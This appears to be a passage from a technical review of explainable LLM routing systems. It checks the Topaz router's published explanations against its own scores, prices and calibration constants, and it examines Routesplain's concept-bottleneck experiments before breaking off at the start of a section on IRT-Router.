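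The floor matters most where q is 1, as it is for technical diagnosis. Without it, the penalty would have no weight, and Claude's match of 0.711 would beat Gemini's 0.709 at every cost sensitivity below 1, however much Claude cost. With the floor, the penalty has a weight of 0.01 × c, which is enough to overcome Claude's 0.002 lead once c reaches roughly 0.2, so Topaz picks Gemini from there. When c is 1, the floor keeps a little weight on quality, so Topaz does not automatically pick the cheapest model.

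### The support desk at three settings

The pool contained Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1. Claude cost the most, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and Mistral cost the least, at $0.10 and $0.30. Topaz assigned them as follows.

| Subtask | Complexity | Quality sensitivity | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
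| Ticket classification | 0.25 | 0.65 | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral |
| Knowledge-base search | 0.50 | 0.55 | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
| Technical diagnosis | 0.95 | 1.00 | Claude | Gemini | Gemini |
| Refund calculation | 0.80 | 0.95 | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral |
| Response drafting | 0.60 | 0.90 | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral |
| Escalation summary | 0.30 | 0.40 | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral |

At the paper's list prices and token estimates, a thousand tickets that pass through all six steps would cost about $73 at c = 0, $36 at c = 0.5 and $11 at c = 1. Using Claude for every step would cost about $104. At c = 1, the diagnosis step accounts for $10 of the $11.

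As cost sensitivity rises, the easy and unimportant steps move to a cheap model first and the diagnosis never does, as a sensible operator would expect. Okamoto and colleagues take this as evidence that Topaz adapts coherently to a budget. It does, but this follows from the formula. As c rises, the score gives less weight to quality and more to cost, so work shifts to cheaper models whatever the skill profiles contain.

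Many of the choices were close. When cost was not a factor, Claude won the diagnosis by 0.002 and the knowledge-base search by 0.007, and Gemini won the refund calculation by 0.005. If Claude's tool-use score had been 0.02 lower, Gemini would have won the diagnosis too. The skill weights behind these scores are round numbers from a language model, mostly multiples of 0.05 or 0.10, so a lead of a few thousandths is a weak reason to prefer one model. The paper treats the margin over the runner-up as a sign of confidence in the decision. The margin shows how far the total would have to move to change the choice, but not how uncertain the benchmark scores and weights are.

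Topaz chose neither GPT-5.2 nor Llama for any step at any of the three settings, though GPT-5.2 often came second. On ticket classification and the escalation summary, several models had a match of exactly 1, and at c = 0 Topaz broke the tie by comparing their scores without the cap. When cost had any weight, it chose the cheapest of the tied models. At c = 0.05, Mistral handled both of these steps and Gemini replaced Claude on the search. Together, these changes reduced the cost of a thousand tickets from $73 to about $49.

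### Working within a fixed budget

A developer who has a fixed sum to spend may find it hard to translate that into a cost sensitivity. Topaz therefore has a second method, which chooses one model for every subtask so as to

maximise Σ q(t) × M(t, m) subject to Σ cost(t, m) ≤ B

where both sums run over the subtasks, m is the model assigned to subtask t, and B is the budget. The cost of a step is its estimated input and output tokens multiplied by the model's prices. A diagnosis that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 2.25 cents on Claude, 1 cent on Gemini and 0.035 cents on Mistral.

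Topaz solves this with dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one subtask at a time. For each possible amount spent so far, it keeps only the best combination of models, because a worse combination at the same price can never be part of the best overall plan. A computer could try all 15,625 combinations of five models across six subtasks, but with twenty subtasks there would be about 95 trillion.

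Okamoto and colleagues tried three budgets for a thousand runs of the support workflow. At $5, Topaz assigned the diagnosis and the refund calculation to Llama and everything else to Mistral. At $50, it assigned ticket classification and the escalation summary to Mistral and the other four steps to Gemini, the same assignment as at c = 0.5. At $100, it moved the diagnosis to Claude and changed nothing else.

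A budget makes individual choices harder to explain. Under the cost-sensitivity formula, Topaz considers each subtask separately, so the scores for the refund calculation fully explain which model got it. Under a budget, the subtasks draw on the same money. The refund calculation may go to a weaker model because the diagnosis used up the funds, and comparing models on refunds alone would not reveal that. Explaining why Gemini didn't get the refund calculation requires identifying which other step would have lost its model and how that would have changed the total.

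### From the log to a written explanation

Topaz records its routing in a structured log called the routing trace. The trace contains the cost sensitivity, the quality sensitivity of each subtask, every model's match, penalty and final score on every subtask, and the winner. With the trace, the skill profiles and the requirements, a reader can recompute each choice under the cost-sensitivity formula and compare the winner with any other model in the pool.

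Topaz then gives the log to a language model, with instructions to explain the result to the agent's developer in three or four sentences. The language model should explain why Topaz chose one model over the others, which skills mattered, and how the developer's preferences affected the outcome. It should also point out where Topaz chose a weaker model to save money. It is told not to use formulas, variables or raw numbers.

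Topaz offers these accounts at two levels. A local explanation covers the choice of model for one subtask, and a global explanation covers how the whole assignment follows from the developer's settings. In the account for c = 0.5, for instance, Gemini replaces Claude on the diagnosis because it offers comparable skills at less than half the cost. A developer can check this reason against the log. The account for c = 1 describes giving the refund calculation to Mistral as "effectively trading off specialized mathematical reasoning" to save money, which warns an operator about that step before any customer receives a wrong refund.

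The developer can respond by changing the settings and running the router again. Lowering the cost sensitivity from 1 to 0.95 returns the refund calculation to Gemini and leaves the other five assignments as they were, for less than half a cent more per ticket. For finer control, the developer can change the quality sensitivity of a single subtask. A router with few, named settings is therefore easier to correct than a neural classifier, which developers usually fix by collecting more data and retraining it.

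The log is faithful by construction because it holds the numbers that Topaz compared. The written explanation may not be, because the instructions for writing it suggest reasons in advance, such as a complex task that needed a strong model despite the expense. A model that follows this suggestion will write a plausible paragraph even if complexity did not decide the choice. The ban on numbers also prevents the explanation from showing how close the choice was. "Claude was the best match for the required reasoning" reads the same for a lead of 0.002 as for a lead of 0.2, although a developer would treat those two cases very differently.

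### What the demonstration leaves untested

The explanations let a developer verify that the models' match scores were equal or nearly so. Okamoto and colleagues claim that developers can verify that savings come from using models whose skills suffice, and not from a hidden loss of quality. Similar match scores don't establish this. Mistral and Gemini both scored 1 on ticket classification, but the paper does not measure how many tickets either model would classify correctly. The log would look the same if Mistral misfiled one ticket in ten and Gemini one in fifty.

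The paper also does not compare Topaz with another router or with a table that a developer fills in by hand. A developer who knew only the prices and the six descriptions might well have given the diagnosis to a strong model and the classification to a cheap one. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the result depends on the benchmarks, the weights and the calibration.

A router built on skill profiles can be tested this way. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 benchmark questions. They had a language model label the skills that each question required, then reduced the labels to 100 by clustering. To estimate each language model's mastery of each skill, they fitted a type of statistical model that education researchers use for exams. On 1,905 questions held back from training, a router that chose the model with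 the highest predicted chance of success answered 65.67% correctly, compared with 61.57% for the strongest single model and 62.05% for a router that looked up similar past questions.

Arda and colleagues also checked whether the skill names were meaningful. Three annotators with engineering degrees judged whether answering a question required the skill paired with it, and the majority accepted 83.6% of 780 pairings. On the held-back questions, the correlation between a model's estimated mastery of the different skills and its accuracy on them averaged 0.73. Both are checks on input validity, and Topaz has had neither. SkillEval's results do not validate Topaz's profiles, which come from different data and a different method. SkillEval's questions were also exam items that did not depend on earlier or later steps.

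Measuring models on an agent's own work would be more informative than using benchmark scores, and Arya and Jain criticise Topaz for relying on benchmarks. Once they had records of two models each doing web-application projects alone, they profiled both on the projects' recurring steps for about $30 in language-model calls. A support desk with a few hundred resolved tickets could do something similar by running Gemini and Mistral on the same refunds and counting how many amounts each gets right. It could use the results in Topaz's formula in place of the mathematics score and keep everything else, including the log. Arya and Jain did not include Topaz in their experiments, so it is unknown how much the measured scores would improve its choices.

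The demonstration of Topaz did not include a user study, although the paper concludes that Topaz enables people to understand, trust and steer routed systems. Developers would have to use the explanations on a workflow with known faults to show whether the explanations help them find the faulty step sooner or only make them feel more confident about the router.

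## Checking Topaz's published explanations against its own numbers

Okamoto and colleagues published the scores behind Topaz's choices at the support desk, together with the explanations that a language model wrote from the log. Readers can use the scores to test whether the explanations match the calculation, a test the paper does not report. Some of the explanations are right, but others credit a model with a skill in which its rival scored higher, or omit the rule that decided the choice.

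The recalculated figures below are not in the paper. They come from applying its formulas to its tables, using the text as revised on 26 March 2026. The workshop proceedings of 13 April list the paper as version 1, with no mention of a correction.

### Which model reasons better

With the cost sensitivity c at 0, Topaz assigns the technical diagnosis to Claude Opus 4.5, and the written reason is Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use". But Claude scores lower than Gemini 3 Pro on logical reasoning, 0.966 to 0.988. Claude leads only on tool use, where the published match scores imply about 0.987 for Claude and 0.953 for Gemini. On this subtask, Claude loses about 0.005 on logic and gains about 0.007 on tool use, so it wins 0.711 to 0.709.

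Changing one score at a time confirms this. Gemini would have been chosen for the diagnosis if the two models had the same tool-use score, and Claude's lead would have been larger if they had the same logic score. So logic counted against Claude, but the explanation presents it as a reason for choosing Claude. An engineer whose agent finds the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusions from it might keep Claude because of this explanation, even though Topaz's profiles rank Gemini higher on logic.

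The instructions for writing the explanation probably contributed to the error. The language model was told to name the most relevant skills and describe how the chosen model excels at them, and logical reasoning has the largest weight in the diagnosis. But the paper's list of the log's contents includes overall match scores but no scores for individual skills. If the list is complete, the language model had to guess which skills produced the match.

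At c = 1, Topaz assigns the diagnosis to Gemini, and the written reason is now Gemini's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use performance". This is fair if Gemini is being compared with the cheap models, such as Mistral Small 3.1, which has a tool-use score of about 0.545. But Claude still has a higher match than Gemini at this setting and loses on price, so readers need to know which model Gemini is being compared with.

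According to Topaz's explanation, ticket classification at c = 0 went to Gemini because it "fully satisfied the required skill sets". The other four models also did, but the explanation doesn't mention the tie-break that decided the choice. A developer would reasonably conclude that the cheaper models lacked the required skills, even though Topaz had rated Mistral as fully adequate at less than a twentieth of Gemini's price.

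The paper's full results include a column for the decisive factor in each choice, and at least one of these short labels is wrong. For the knowledge-base search at c = 0.05, the column attributes Gemini's win to its match outweighing a small cost. But Gemini's match in that row is 0.981, lower than the 0.995 of the runner-up, Claude, so Gemini won because it was cheaper.

Other explanations match the numbers. Claude did win the search at c = 0 because of tool use, as the paper says. Gemini's score for mathematical reasoning is about 1.00, the highest possible, so its mathematical strength is a good reason for giving it the refund calculation. The warning that Mistral is cheap but weaker at mathematical reasoning is also accurate. A developer who read only the prose could not tell these explanations from the faulty ones.

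Because the explanations can't include numbers, the word "superior" suggests a difference that a support desk might notice. The published match scores are given to three decimals, so Claude's lead on the diagnosis could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003.

### Settings that the explanations leave out

Some choices depended on constants that Okamoto and colleagues set by hand. They tried nine values for the calibration factor κ and chose 0.2, the only one of the nine at which Claude has a higher match than Gemini on the diagnosis.

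| κ | Claude and Gemini on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gemini ahead by about 0.002 |
| 0.2 | Claude ahead by 0.002 |
| 0.3 | Gemini ahead by about 0.007 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Tied at 1 |

When κ is 0.3, both models fully meet the need for tool use, so Claude's advantage there no longer counts and the choice depends on their logic scores. When κ is 0.1, neither model meets the need for summarisation, and Gemini gains from its higher score on that skill. An explanation that attributed the choice of Claude to a κ of 0.2 would be accurate, but it would give little reason to prefer Claude.

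With κ at 1, which amounts to no calibration, all five models would tie on the diagnosis, and Mistral would win at any cost sensitivity above 0 because it is the cheapest. The same would happen on the search and the reply. The written explanations attribute the use of expensive models to the difficulty of the work, but without calibration, Topaz would have treated nearly all of this work as easy enough for its cheapest model.

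Okamoto and colleagues disclose the factor and argue for it. Their stated rule was to take the smallest value that separated the models without letting more than one model per subtask reach the cap. But at the published value of 0.2, all five models reach the cap on ticket classification and on the escalation summary, which breaks the rule.

The other constant is the minimum of 0.01 for the quality and cost weights. At c = 1, which the paper calls cost-optimal, cost nearly decides the choice of model on most subtasks. The weight on cost is about five times the weight on quality for the refund calculation, and 150 times for the escalation summary. But the diagnosis has a quality sensitivity of 1.00, so the minimum sets both weights to 0.01. Quality and cost therefore count equally and Gemini keeps the subtask, although a developer would expect cost to decide everything at this setting.

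According to the paper, Gemini stays because the diagnosis is complex and requires more logical reasoning than cheaper models can provide. Complexity matters, since the models would tie on an easier step. But Gemini reaches only 52% of the required level of logical reasoning, and no model could reach much more. Gemini is also chosen only within a narrow range of quality sensitivity. If the language model that profiles the subtasks had given the diagnosis a quality sensitivity of 0.95, as it did the refund calculation, Gemini's score would have fallen just below zero while Mistral's stayed above it. Gemini would then not have been chosen, even though the diagnosis was just as complex.

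### A budget overrun that the listed prices do not produce

With a budget of $50 for a thousand runs, Topaz assigned the diagnosis to Gemini. According to the written explanation, models like Claude "were excluded to prevent a budget overrun". Topaz assigned the diagnosis to Claude only when the budget was $100.

At the prices and token estimates in the paper, a thousand runs of the $100 assignment cost as follows.

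| Subtask | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket classification | Mistral | $0.06 |
| Knowledge-base search | Gemini | $13.00 |
| Technical diagnosis | Claude | $22.50 |
| Refund calculation | Gemini | $4.80 |
| Response drafting | Gemini | $7.80 |
| Escalation summary | Mistral | $0.38 |
| Total | | $48.54 |

So Claude would have fitted within the $50 budget. Okamoto and colleagues write that this assignment uses practically all of the $100 budget, but it uses less than half. The remaining money would have covered Claude for the search as well, bringing the total to $63.04 and improving the overall match.

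An unreported setting might explain the difference. Programs that use this method often count money in fixed units, and the paper does not give the unit. Rounding the cost of every step up to a whole dollar cannot account for all three published results, however. It would bring the assignment to $51, over the $50 budget, but six steps would then cost at least $6, and the paper reports a solution for $5. Claude would also still be affordable for the search with a $100 budget.

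An outdated price for Claude Opus 4.5 can explain Topaz's published assignments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the same prices as in the paper. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) also lists these prices for Opus 4.5, but lists $15 and $75 for the earlier Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. With the earlier models' prices used for Opus 4.5, the formulas give the published assignments at all three budgets and come very close to Gemini's published cost penalties.

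| | Published | Claude at $5 and $25 | Claude at $15 and $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the $100 assignment | "practically all" of it | $48.54 | $93.54 |
| Gemini's penalty, search | 0.154 | 0.466 | 0.154 |
| Gemini's penalty, diagnosis | 0.144 | 0.436 | 0.144 |
| Gemini's penalty, refund | 0.142 | 0.427 | 0.141 |

This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the calculation used a price for Claude that was three times too high. The penalties for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.008 or 0.009, fit neither price. A token estimate for Claude that was three times too high would have the same effect as the old price. One written explanation, that Gemini handles the diagnosis at less than half of Claude's cost, fits the current price better, since at the old price Gemini would have cost less than a sixth as much.

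If the old price is the cause, the explanation of the $100 assignment still gives the wrong reason. It attributes the choice of Claude for the diagnosis to that subtask's maximum quality sensitivity, and the paper adds that no other upgrade brought as much quality per dollar. But moving the search to Claude would have added 0.0077 to the weighted match, almost four times the 0.002 gained on the diagnosis, while costing only about a fifth more. At the old price, Topaz chose the smaller improvement because the larger one would have brought the total to $105.54, which was over budget. A developer who knew this might well have raised the budget.

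The error also affects which model is chosen at a given cost sensitivity (c). With the correct penalty, Gemini's score for the search at c = 0.5 falls from 0.235 to 0.165, so Mistral is chosen with 0.225. The search switches from Gemini to Mistral at c ≈ 0.30 instead of c ≈ 0.56. Lowering c from 1 to 0.95 returns the refund calculation to Gemini in the published results, but would not do so with the correct penalty.

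At the listed prices and c = 1, Topaz would not assign the diagnosis to Gemini either. Gemini would score 0.0027, while Mistral would score at least 0.0039 even if its logical reasoning were zero. The diagnosis, the most critical step, would go to Mistral or Llama, the two cheapest models, and the cost of a thousand tickets would drop from about $11 to under $2. The paper, however, presents Gemini's assignment to the diagnosis at this setting as evidence that Topaz protects demanding work under strict cost limits.

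### What the summarisation score measures

An explanation that matches the scores can also mislead if the scores are unsound. Topaz's summarisation score is based entirely on users' votes between web-search answers in Search Arena. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 of these votes to see which features of an answer were associated with winning.

Longer answers tended to win, which is a problem for a test of summarising, since the escalation summary has to reduce about 3,000 tokens to 250. Answers with more citations also tended to win, almost regardless of whether the citations were relevant. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the association with winning was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that a vote records one user's preference.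 When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Search Arena votes still contain some information about summarising, because combining several web pages into an answer is a related skill. But nobody has shown that the ratings predict how well a model condenses a support ticket, and there is reason to suspect that voters favour padded answers.

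Topaz may not have had ratings for two of its five models, Llama and Mistral. Both have a summarisation score of 0.817, which is 1,000 divided by the top rating of 1,224. The leaderboard dated 29 January 2026 from Arena (2026), the organisation that collects the votes, lists 19 models, none from Meta or Mistral. Dividing its ratings of 1,219, 1,218 and 1,179 by 1,224 gives the paper's other three scores, 0.996, 0.995 and 0.963. The lowest rating on the leaderboard is 1,008, so no listed model has a rating of 1,000. The most likely explanation is that someone filled in 1,000, a common starting value in such rating systems, for both missing models. The paper does not say so, and the numbers could have another source.

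A filled-in Search Arena rating would affect more than summarisation, because Search Arena also carries 36% of the weight in the writing score and 23% in the tool-use score. Yet the explanation for c = 1 justifies Mistral's assignments by its "sufficient capabilities for summarization and writing", which reads like a finding about Mistral.

The word "sufficient" means little here, because every rated model qualifies. With κ at 0.2, a model fully meets the escalation summary's summarisation requirement if its Search Arena rating is at least 918. Every model on the leaderboard is at least 90 points above that, and the apparent default of 1,000 is 82 points above it. The score therefore gives no protection against choosing a poor summariser for the step that depends most on summarisation.

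### Repairing the explanations

These faults could be found only because Topaz shows its numbers, which is a real advantage of Okamoto and colleagues' design. A neural classifier would have had no logic scores to compare and no penalty to trace back to an old price. Most of the faults take only arithmetic to find, and fixing the price means changing two numbers.

But the checks required the tables in the paper's appendix, a separate price list and a leaderboard. The explanations don't refer to any of these or indicate that anything is wrong. Okamoto and colleagues offer the explanations as a way for developers to audit the router, but a developer who relied on them for that would have missed every fault described above. The log makes Topaz open to inspection, and the explanations are a useful guide to it only if someone, or some program, has compared the two.

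The simplest fix is to lift the ban on numbers. Each explanation should give the runner-up and the margin, state when models tied and which rule broke the tie, and name any constant that decided the result. Topaz can find these constants by rerunning the calculation with κ at the neighbouring values, and again without the floor, and reporting whether the winner changes. With five models and six subtasks, the extra runs take very little compute. Too many decimals could make small differences look meaningful, so a margin of 0.002 might be better described as a near tie, with the figure in brackets.

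A program could also check every sentence of an explanation before a developer sees it. Miroyan and colleagues checked citations in a similar way, splitting each answer into claims and using a language model to classify whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Routing explanations are easier to check because most of their claims are about numbers. The language model that writes the explanation could list its claims in a fixed form, such as "Claude, logical reasoning, higher than Gemini", and ordinary code could look up the two scores.

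That check would reject the claim that Claude leads in logic, because 0.966 is less than 0.988. It would mark the reason for choosing Gemini for ticket classification as irrelevant, because the same statement holds for all five models. For the budget explanation, the program would add up the six costs. It should remove claims that no single number supports, such as "Gemini suits high-stakes work", or label them as opinion. A stricter option is to drop the language model and fill in fixed sentences from the log. These explanations would be duller to read but could not contain invented reasons.

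Neither option would have caught the price or the apparent default rating, because an explanation can match a log that contains a wrong number. Catching these requires a log that records where each input came from. Every price needs a source and a date, so that a program can compare it with the provider's current list, and every filled-in score needs a label that also appears in the explanation.

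With these changes, the explanation for the diagnosis at c = 0 might read: "Claude and Gemini were nearly tied (0.711 to 0.709). Claude scored higher on tool use and Gemini on logical reasoning. Gemini costs less than half as much and would win if the calibration factor were 0.1 or 0.3." This fits within the length the original instructions allow, and most developers who read it would probably choose Gemini.

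## Controlled experiments on routers built from readable features

Recalculating Topaz's tables showed where its explanations contradict its numbers, but not whether better numbers would have led to better choices. Testing this requires changing one part of a router and checking the results against known answers. *Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on a router for software questions.

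Routesplain describes each query by named properties, called concepts, and then picks a model using only those concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020, and researchers have mostly used it to classify images. For example, a bird classifier of this kind first identifies features such as wing colour and beak shape in a photograph, then names the species from those features alone. The design is attractive for routing because the log can list everything the final choice could have depended on.

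### How Routesplain chooses a model

Štorek and colleagues collected 38,685 questions with checkable answers and gave each one to 16 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and several versions of Grok and Llama.

| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Complete a Python function | 1,140 |
| Write a Python function from instructions | 1,140 |
| Repair faulty Python code | 5,124 |
| Repair faulty Python code, given a report of the failure | 5,124 |
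| Work out a program's input from its output | 800 |
| Work out a program's output from its input | 800 |
| Answer computer science questions in 29 human languages | 11,890 |
| Complete code in 24 programming languages | 12,667 |

The models' strengths varied by programming language. The Llama models all scored above 93% on PHP, while OpenAI's reasoning models did well on Rust and Swift. Some gaps are odd, such as Grok 3 mini scoring 52 percentage points higher on Java than the larger Grok 3. A router can exploit such a gap even if no one knows its cause, which might just be the format of the answers.

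Routesplain converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A small neural network, the concept network, turns the embedding into values for the query's task, subject domain, software libraries, human language, programming language and complexity. A second small network, the selection network, uses these values to score each of the 16 models, and the model with the highest score answers the query.

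Štorek and colleagues represented a query's complexity as three numbers: the share of reasoning models that failed on it, the share of the other models that failed, and the share of all 16 models that failed.

The researchers trained the two networks separately. The concept network h learned to

minimise Σ BCE(h(x), c)

where x is a query's embedding, c is its true concept values, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. The selection network g learned to

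minimise Σ [BCE(g(c), y) + λ × g(c) · cost(x)]

where y records which models answered correctly and cost(x) is what each would have charged, on a common scale. During training, g received the true concepts. In use, it receives the values that h predicts.

Because λ is part of the training, price has a less regular effect here than in the general routing formula. If the penalty is summed over the models, a perfectly trained network gives a model with success probability p the score

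s = p − λ × cost × s(1 − s).

With λ at 1 and a cost of 1, a model with an 80% chance of success scores 0.55 and one with a 99% chance scores 0.90, so the same price lowers the first score by 0.25 and the second by 0.09. An operator cannot tell from these scores how much of the difference between two models comes from ability and how much from price. Changing λ also requires retraining, although this takes only about a minute on one GPU.

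### The accuracy given up for readable concepts

Routesplain did better than any single model. At λ = 0.1, it was 8.52 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1 and cost 39% less. At λ = 4, it still beat o1, the most accurate single model, at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

For a more demanding comparison, Štorek and colleagues trained a router without concepts to predict directly from the same embeddings which models would succeed. They trained each router five times at 20 values of λ, from 0 to 10, and tested both on about 3,900 held-out questions. These are some of the results, in percent correct.

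| λ | Routesplain | Black box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.27 | 63.46 | −1.19 |
| 0.1 | 62.10 | 62.71 | −0.61 |
| 0.3 | 61.20 | 61.94 | −0.74 |
| 0.4 | 60.54 | 61.46 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 58.58 | 58.61 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 55.45 | 54.32 | +1.13 |
| 10 | 48.19 | 47.64 | +0.55 |

The paper's table does not support its abstract's claim that Routesplain equals or surpasses every black-box router. At λ = 0, the black box answered about 46 more questions correctly than Routesplain. Štorek and colleagues count three settings where the black box was significantly better (λ = 0, 0.3 and 0.4) and one where Routesplain was (λ = 3). At λ = 0.3, one of their two statistical tests narrowly missed the usual threshold.

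With 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance, so Routesplain's single win is weak evidence. The black box's lead at low λ is more convincing, because its average was higher at all eight settings from 0 to 0.7. The results suggest that using readable concepts lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when cost has little weight, and by little or nothing when cost matters more. However, the table compares only accuracy, and two routers can spend different amounts at the same λ.

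For most operators, losing one point would be a reasonable trade-off for being able to find out why the router chose as it did. Further tests are needed to show whether Routesplain's concepts make this possible.

### Removing concepts and correcting them

Štorek and colleagues removed one group of concepts at a time, retrained the router and measured the loss of accuracy. In a separate test, they left the router as it was and replaced the predicted values of one group with the true ones.

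| Concept group | Removed, λ = 0 | Removed, λ = 4 | True values, λ = 0 | True values, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.27 | 53.98 | 62.27 | 53.98 |
| Task | 62.27 | 53.48 | 62.30 | 53.89 |
| Domain | 62.19 | 53.81 | 62.27 | 53.92 |
| Libraries | 61.69 | 52.56 | 62.26 | 53.92 |
| Human language | 62.11 | 52.71 | 62.26 | 53.90 |
| Programming language | 60.43 | 51.08 | 62.27 | 53.98 |
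| Complexity | 61.45 | 48.43 | 66.32 | 57.02 |

Different concepts matter at different budgets. Removing the query's human language from the router's inputs barely lowers the score at λ = 0 but lowers it by 1.27 points at λ = 4. The expensive models handle most languages well, whereas the cheap ones do poorly on languages such as Wolof, so language information is useful only when the router is set to save money. Complexity matters most at λ = 4, where the router has to identify the queries a cheap model can handle.

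These results do not show which concepts the original router relied on, because a retrained router can use other concepts instead. Removing the task had no effect at λ = 0, but the original router may well have used it. A question in Telugu, for example, is almost certainly one of the translated computer science questions, so a retrained router can infer the task from the human language. Štorek and colleagues make a similar point about their data, in which few tasks come in more than one human or programming language. The removal test therefore measures whether a group holds information that the others lack. Because it averages over thousands of queries, it also cannot confirm the explanation of any one choice.

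Supplying true values is a cleaner test because it leaves the router unchanged. At λ = 0, true values for complexity raised accuracy by 4.05 points, while those for any other group added no more than 0.03. Most groups had few errors to correct. On a standard score that combines missed labels and false alarms, the concept network reached more than 99% for task, domain and human language, and 94% for programming language. It scored only 75% for libraries, but correcting those errors still did not help.

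Štorek and colleagues conclude that predicting complexity is the main bottleneck. The predicted shares were off by 0.176 on average, or about three models out of 16.

The results also show that users gain little from being able to correct a concept, a promoted feature of these routers that is meant to lead to a better choice. A user can see that the router misclassified TypeScript as JavaScript, but correcting such errors made no measurable difference on average. Complexity is the only concept worth correcting, but nobody can tell from reading a query what share of 16 models will fail on it.

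### What complexity measures

The 4.05-point gain is harder to achieve than it seems, because a query's true complexity partly reveals which models answer it correctly. Suppose every reasoning model failed on a query and half of the others succeeded. Given the true values, the selection network can avoid reasoning models, but no one could have known to do so before running them. If the values show that no model failed, the cheapest is a safe choice. A perfect judge of difficulty that sees only the query's text might gain much less than 4.05 points.

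The name "complexity" is also misleading, because the value depends on which models are in the pool as well as on the query. Retiring o3, as OpenAI has announced, would raise the complexity of queries that o3 answered correctly and other models did not. An elementary question in Wolof counts as complex because few models know Wolof. A question with a faulty answer key would get the highest value.

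When a log lists high complexity as the reason for choosing o3, it means the concept network predicted that many models would fail. This can be a faithful reason, but an engineer learns little about the query from it. For code-writing tasks, Štorek and colleagues tried replacing complexity with traditional measures such as the number of lines and branches, and found no improvement. They suspect the difficulty lies in combining library calls correctly, which those measures miss.

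The concept network may also base its predictions partly on recognising individual questions. The 11,890 computer science questions are 410 questions, each in 29 languages. The paper describes a split into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, but doesn't say whether translations of a question stayed together. If they did not, the network could have learned from the Spanish version that most models get a question wrong, and then given the French version a high complexity. This would help both routers in the comparison, so it would not favour either, but both would be less accurate on new questions.

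### Switching the programming language

To check that a concept has the effect its name suggests, Štorek and colleagues made up concept values instead of taking them from queries. They chose five pairs of programming languages, such as PHP and Rust, and generated 1,000 sets of values for each pair. Every set described an English request for code completion in the general domain with no libraries, and the complexity values were random. They ran each set twice, changing only the programming language.

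After the switch, the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by 37 percentage points. Those models also moved up by 2.65 places on average in the ranking of 16. Switching to PHP favoured the Llama models and switching to Rust favoured OpenAI's reasoning models, in line with their measured strengths.

This test is an intervention in the strict sense, and it is good evidence that the selection network responds sensibly to the programming language. But no text entered the router, so the test did not evaluate the concept network. For example, a request to rewrite a PHP program in Rust involves both languages, and the concept network might output either.

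The random complexity values are another weakness. The share of all models that failed must lie between the shares for the two groups that make up the pool. If the researchers drew the three numbers independently, at least two thirds of the sets described impossible queries, and the network's response to those sets is a poor guide to its response to real queries.

A fuller test would use questions that people have already translated between programming languages, as in the 12,667 code-completion questions. Running the PHP and Rust versions of one problem through both networks would show whether the choice changes for the stated reason. The complexity values would also change, so the experimenter could then hold them fixed to see how much of the shift came from the language alone.

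### Information hidden in the concept values

A concept bottleneck can have a subtler fault called leakage. The values passed between the two networks are decimals, which can carry information beyond their labels. Suppose the concept network gives "PHP" a value of 0.97 for short questions and 0.91 for long ones. Both mean PHP to a reader, but the selection network could choose a model because 0.91 indicates a long question, while the log would attribute the choice to PHP.

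Training both networks together encourages leakage, because it adjusts the concept network's outputs to carry any information that improves the final choice. Štorek and colleagues avoided this by training the networks separately. They trained the concept network only to predict concepts, so its training did not reward encoding other information in those predictions. The selection network was trained on true labels, which for PHP are exactly 0 or 1, so it could not learn to extract extra information from a value like 0.91.

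The true-value test provides some further evidence on whether the decimals carried useful extra information. If they had, replacing them with zeros and ones should have lowered accuracy. For every group except complexity, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points at any of the three settings tested, well within the variation between training runs. Individual choices could still have changed without affecting overall accuracy. In-between values can also influence a choice by accident, because training did not determine how the selection network should treat a value of 0.6 for PHP and 0.4 for JavaScript.

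Separate training does not protect complexity in this way, because the true complexity values are decimals that contain information about outcomes. The selection network learned from these values which combinations of failure rates go with which models. The concept network can base its prediction on anything in the embedding that correlates with failure, including the style of a particular test. A reader who sees a complexity of 0.7 cannot tell what produced it.

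A simple check would be to round the yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1 and complexity to the nearest tenth, then count how many routing choices change. The paper doesn't report this count, but anyone with the trained router could produce it in seconds.

Even without leakage, a list of concepts only partly explains a choice. Štorek and colleagues call the concepts faithful because the router uses them and nothing else. The selection network does use only the concepts, by design, which is a stronger guarantee than Topaz's written explanations offer. But the layer sizes and the total of 462,000 parameters imply about 227 concepts, and the selection network that combines them is a neural network that people cannot read. The log lists the concepts that could have affected the choice, but not which one decided it or which model came second.

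Operators could get that information by changing one concept at a time in a query and rerunning the selection network. This would take little time, since the two networks process the whole test set in less than a hundredth of a second. Štorek and colleagues show that the router can be tested this way, and they test its average behaviour. They do not report testing individual queries, so they have not shown that the router gives a correct reason for a particular choice.

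### Query difficulty and model ability

Other designers make the scores readable rather than the description of the query. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, borrow item response theory, which education researchers use to estimate how able students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of answers. The router treats each language model as a student and each query as a question. It predicts the probability of a correct answer as

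P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b − a · θ))

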